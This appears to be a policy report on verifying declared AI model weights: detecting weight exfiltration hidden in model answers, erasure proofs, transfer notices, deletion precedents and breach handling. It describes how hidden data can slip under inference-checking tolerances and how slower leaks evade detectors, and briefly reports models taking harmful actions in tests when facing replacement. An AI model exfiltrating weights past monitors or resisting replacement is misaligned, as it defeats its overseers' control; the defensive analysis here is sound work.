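Someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to limit this. The company logs every prompt and answer, along with the random seed used to choose the model's tokens. A separate, trusted server reruns a random selection of the prompts with the same seeds and compares the tokens. Honest runs differ slightly because of rounding in the chips, so the checker must tolerate a few mismatches, and any hidden data has to fit within that tolerance.

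The researchers tested models with about 3 billion to 30 billion weights. They calculated the most information that any answer accepted by the checker could carry, rather than staging a particular theft. For the largest model, this limit was less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry, which would slow a leak at least 200-fold. In their example, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

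A very large service would leak much faster. Cankaya and colleagues apply the result to the cluster of 200,000 chips and find that, in the worst case, a 1-terabyte model could leak out in under three days even with the checks in place. This is roughly consistent with the first estimate, because the cluster sends out about 140 times as much text a day as the service in the first example. The best remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that the checker does not have to accept any mismatches. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for this.

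False alarms are another concern. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the earlier classification as an alarm that went off at the first answer containing a token classified as dangerous. This alarm flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. The test covered one simple way to use the classification, as the earlier paper had left open how to combine evidence from many answers.

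Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and sets off an alarm at 200. The score rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and falls when an answer contains none. If the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration, an honest service has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In tests on four models, the method raised no false alarms and caught every leak of the simpler kind, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Over 250 answers, it missed some slower, more careful leaks, including all of those tested on one model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that leaks this slow might sufficiently delay the theft of a whole model, but could still carry small secrets such as a key.

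Both papers assume that the company wants to catch the leak. They rely on accurate logs and an honest checker, and the earlier paper also assumes that nobody carries away a drive. If the company might be responsible, inspectors need evidence the company cannot alter. Cankaya and colleagues propose their device for this case. Optical splitters give each side its own view of the signals, and the inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic. They can later pick a hash, require the company to produce the matching data, and have the computation rerun on a trusted cluster. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but nobody appears to have built one.

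### Notice of transfers

Some copies have to leave a building for legitimate reasons, such as when a developer opens a new site. Giving notice of these transfers requires no new technology. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement already requires a state to notify the IAEA of larger exports of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before the material is packed for shipping.

For weights, the sender would name the model, the destination, the new custodian and the reason for the transfer. The recipient would confirm on arrival that the hash matches, and both sites would keep their logs. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer above an enclave's limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Inspectors could check these transfers more easily, because they could number and seal each drive, then see it returned or destroyed. The rule would also burden developers that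 train one model at several sites, and the draft leaves open whether such training would still be feasible.

An honest company may have to move a model immediately, for example during a fire or a cyberattack. The rule should allow this if the company reports the transfer within a day. Requiring notice will not by itself stop a party that intends to cheat, but it makes an unannounced copy at a new site a breach in itself.

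Scher and Thiergart suggest combining the controls by using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They present this as a way to monitor every running copy of a model. It would also reduce the number of places inspectors have to search for new copies.

### Proving that a device has been erased

An agreement may require a party to delete a model, or a company may want to remove one from its list. Inspectors can confirm deletion from a particular device with a proof of secure erasure, which Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, define as a protocol in which a device gives evidence that it has erased its memory while the protocol was running. A simple version has four steps:

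1. The inspectors establish the device's full capacity and disconnect it from other machines.
2. They fill it completely with fresh random data.
3. They send it a random key and ask for a hash of the key together with everything the device now stores.
4. They calculate the same hash from their own copy of the random data and compare the two.

The device can answer correctly only if it still has all the random data, which leaves no room for anything else. Because random data cannot be compressed, a device that had kept just 20 bytes of its old contents would have to guess 160 missing bits, with a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of success. The inspectors send the key last so that the device cannot work out the answer in advance and then discard the data.

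Disconnecting the device matters because a second machine could otherwise store the random data and calculate the answer for it. Most earlier protocols need complete isolation, but Bursuc and colleagues designed three that only require communication with any outside helper to be relatively slow. Other protocols take less time but cover less of the memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) found that one of the less demanding ones erases only a small fraction of a device's memory.

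Much of this research concerns small connected devices. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives the example of a device changing owners. A modern storage drive is more complicated, because its controller manages spare capacity that the inspectors would also have to include. For a handful of drives, shredding is simpler and more certain, and replacements are cheap.

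Key control is a faster way to disable a model. If every copy is encrypted and the key exists only in a few modules, destroying those modules makes all the copies unusable, including ones the developer has forgotten.

Neither a proof of erasure nor the destruction of encryption keys can show that no other copy exists. A proof of erasure covers one device on one day, and it would look the same if the holder had copied the model onto another drive the day before. Destroying the keys leaves any unencrypted copy usable. The register should therefore record "deleted from these devices on this date", never just "deleted".

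### What American regulators have accepted as proof

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 its settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, gave the company 90 days to delete the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from children's data. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete the images they had received and anything they had developed from those images.

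The commission relied mainly on the companies' word that they had complied. Everalbum had to send it a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The commission can demand further sworn reports and records, but the order does not provide for an outside technician to search the company's storage.

A sworn statement is useful because it makes a named person liable for a lie, but one of the commission's own cases shows how little a written assurance can prove. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had certified to Facebook that it had deleted data about Facebook's users. That certification was Facebook's only evidence of the deletion, and it came from the company with the strongest reason to keep the data. In March 2018 Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed, which the consultancy denied. The commission's 2019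 order required the consultancy to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

An agreement should require more than a sworn statement that a model has been deleted. The holder could also supply a list of the devices that held copies, the deletion logs and confirmation from the cloud company, and inspectors could witness the erasure of the main copies. This evidence would show that the holder had made a serious effort to delete every copy, but it would not prove that none remained.

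### Reasons to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that some of its models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, it said that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. The commitment does not cover every checkpoint or experiment, and it includes no plan for who would look after the weights if the company failed.

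Inspectors have their own reasons to want companies to keep old models. They need a listed model to test whether a suspicious file descends from it, and they need a training run's checkpoints to replay part of that run. A company that deletes an old model also loses its best means of answering a later accusation, as Iraq found after destroying weapons without keeping adequate records.

Deletion makes sense for a model whose theft would be catastrophic, but sealed storage is better for most others. The holder encrypts the model and splits the key in two. The first part is a random string as long as the key, and the second is that string combined with the key bit by bit. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key, but together they restore it. If the holder keeps one part and the inspectorate the other, neither can open the archive alone. Anthropic could keep its promise under such a rule,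 because it would preserve the weights without being able to run them. Like deletion, sealing covers only the copies that the holder hands over.

### Updates, errors and breaches

A list that changes often needs different deadlines for different events. Under the standard safeguards agreement, states report changes in their nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, required notice of many changes within five days and a full exchange of data every six months. A weights agreement could combine the two approaches:

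- **Within a day:** a suspected theft or leak, or an emergency transfer.
- **Within five days:** a newly finished model above the threshold, a deletion, or the discovery of an unlisted model.
- **Every 90 days:** a complete updated list, on the same schedule as the draft treaty's chip register.
- **Every year:** a sworn statement from a senior officer, and a new search of randomly chosen storage.

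Each 90-day list should come with a new sealed root and a log of changes. The old list plus additions minus deletions must equal the new list, and the original version of a corrected entry should stay visible next to its replacement. Otherwise a party could gradually rewrite its baseline through small amendments.

For the first year after the initial declaration, a holder should be able to add any forgotten model without penalty, unless inspectors have already asked about it. A year gives companies time to work through old backups and expiring contracts. After that, a holder should avoid a penalty only if it reports the model within five days of finding it and the evidence suggests that nobody has used the model since the baseline date. Without such a rule, a declaration can go on changing for a long time, as Syria's did through 17 amendments.

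*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates procedural violations from substantive ones. A party that refuses to cooperate may not have broken the main rule, but the agreement can define refusal as a procedural violation and presume that it points to a substantive one. Applied to an inventory, the distinction gives four outcomes:

| Finding | Treatment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date or format in the entry for a genuine file | Error | Corrected entry |
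| An unlisted model, reported promptly, with no sign of use | Late find | New entry and a wider search |
| A late report, missing log or unannounced transfer | Procedural breach | Formal finding and more inspections |
| An unlisted model that the holder used, copied or concealed | Substantive breach | The agreement's penalties |

### One late find from start to finish

On 5 March 2029, 14 months after the baseline date and after the first-year grace period has ended, an engineer at the example developer finds a 2-terabyte file of weights while closing an old cloud account. The file matches none of the 41 filed entries and none of the 1,500 sets in the site record.

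The developer does not open, move or delete the file. It asks the cloud company to freeze the account and take a read-only snapshot, and it notifies the inspectorate on 7 March. The notice includes the file's hash, where it was found and who found it.

The inspectors then try to establish what the file is. Comparing weights on a trusted cluster shows that it descends from Model 01, the declared base model. The developer says the file is the last save of a 41st branch, which it abandoned in June 2027. The developer's booking records, created long before anyone asked about the file, fit this explanation. A branch of the usual size takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the records for that month show a run of that size with no matching entry.

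Next the inspectors check whether anyone has used the file. The cloud company's access logs show that the last complete read was in August 2027, before the baseline date. The inspectors interview the three people who had the password. They also run the model and find that it is no more capable than the declared branches, so the developer had little to gain by hiding it.

The first search missed the account because it belonged to a subsidiary that had closed, and the developer had searched only accounts on its current bills. The developer now searches the subsidiary's other five accounts and finds two forgotten adapters. The next 90-day list has 42 entries, and the site record grows to 1,503 sets. The inspectorate records a late find and imposes no penalty.

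If the logs had recorded three complete reads in 2028, each ending at a chip cluster, the finding would be a substantive breach, because the developer would have used an undeclared model. If the developer had waited until April to report the file, it would have committed a procedural breach even if its explanation was true. If the cloud company had kept logs for only a year, nobody could tell whether anyone had read the file in January 2028. The inspectors should then record the case as unresolved and check the developer more often.

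Even complete logs would cover only this account. Someone could have copied the branch to a portable drive in 2027, before the developer uploaded it, and the investigation would not have detected that copy.
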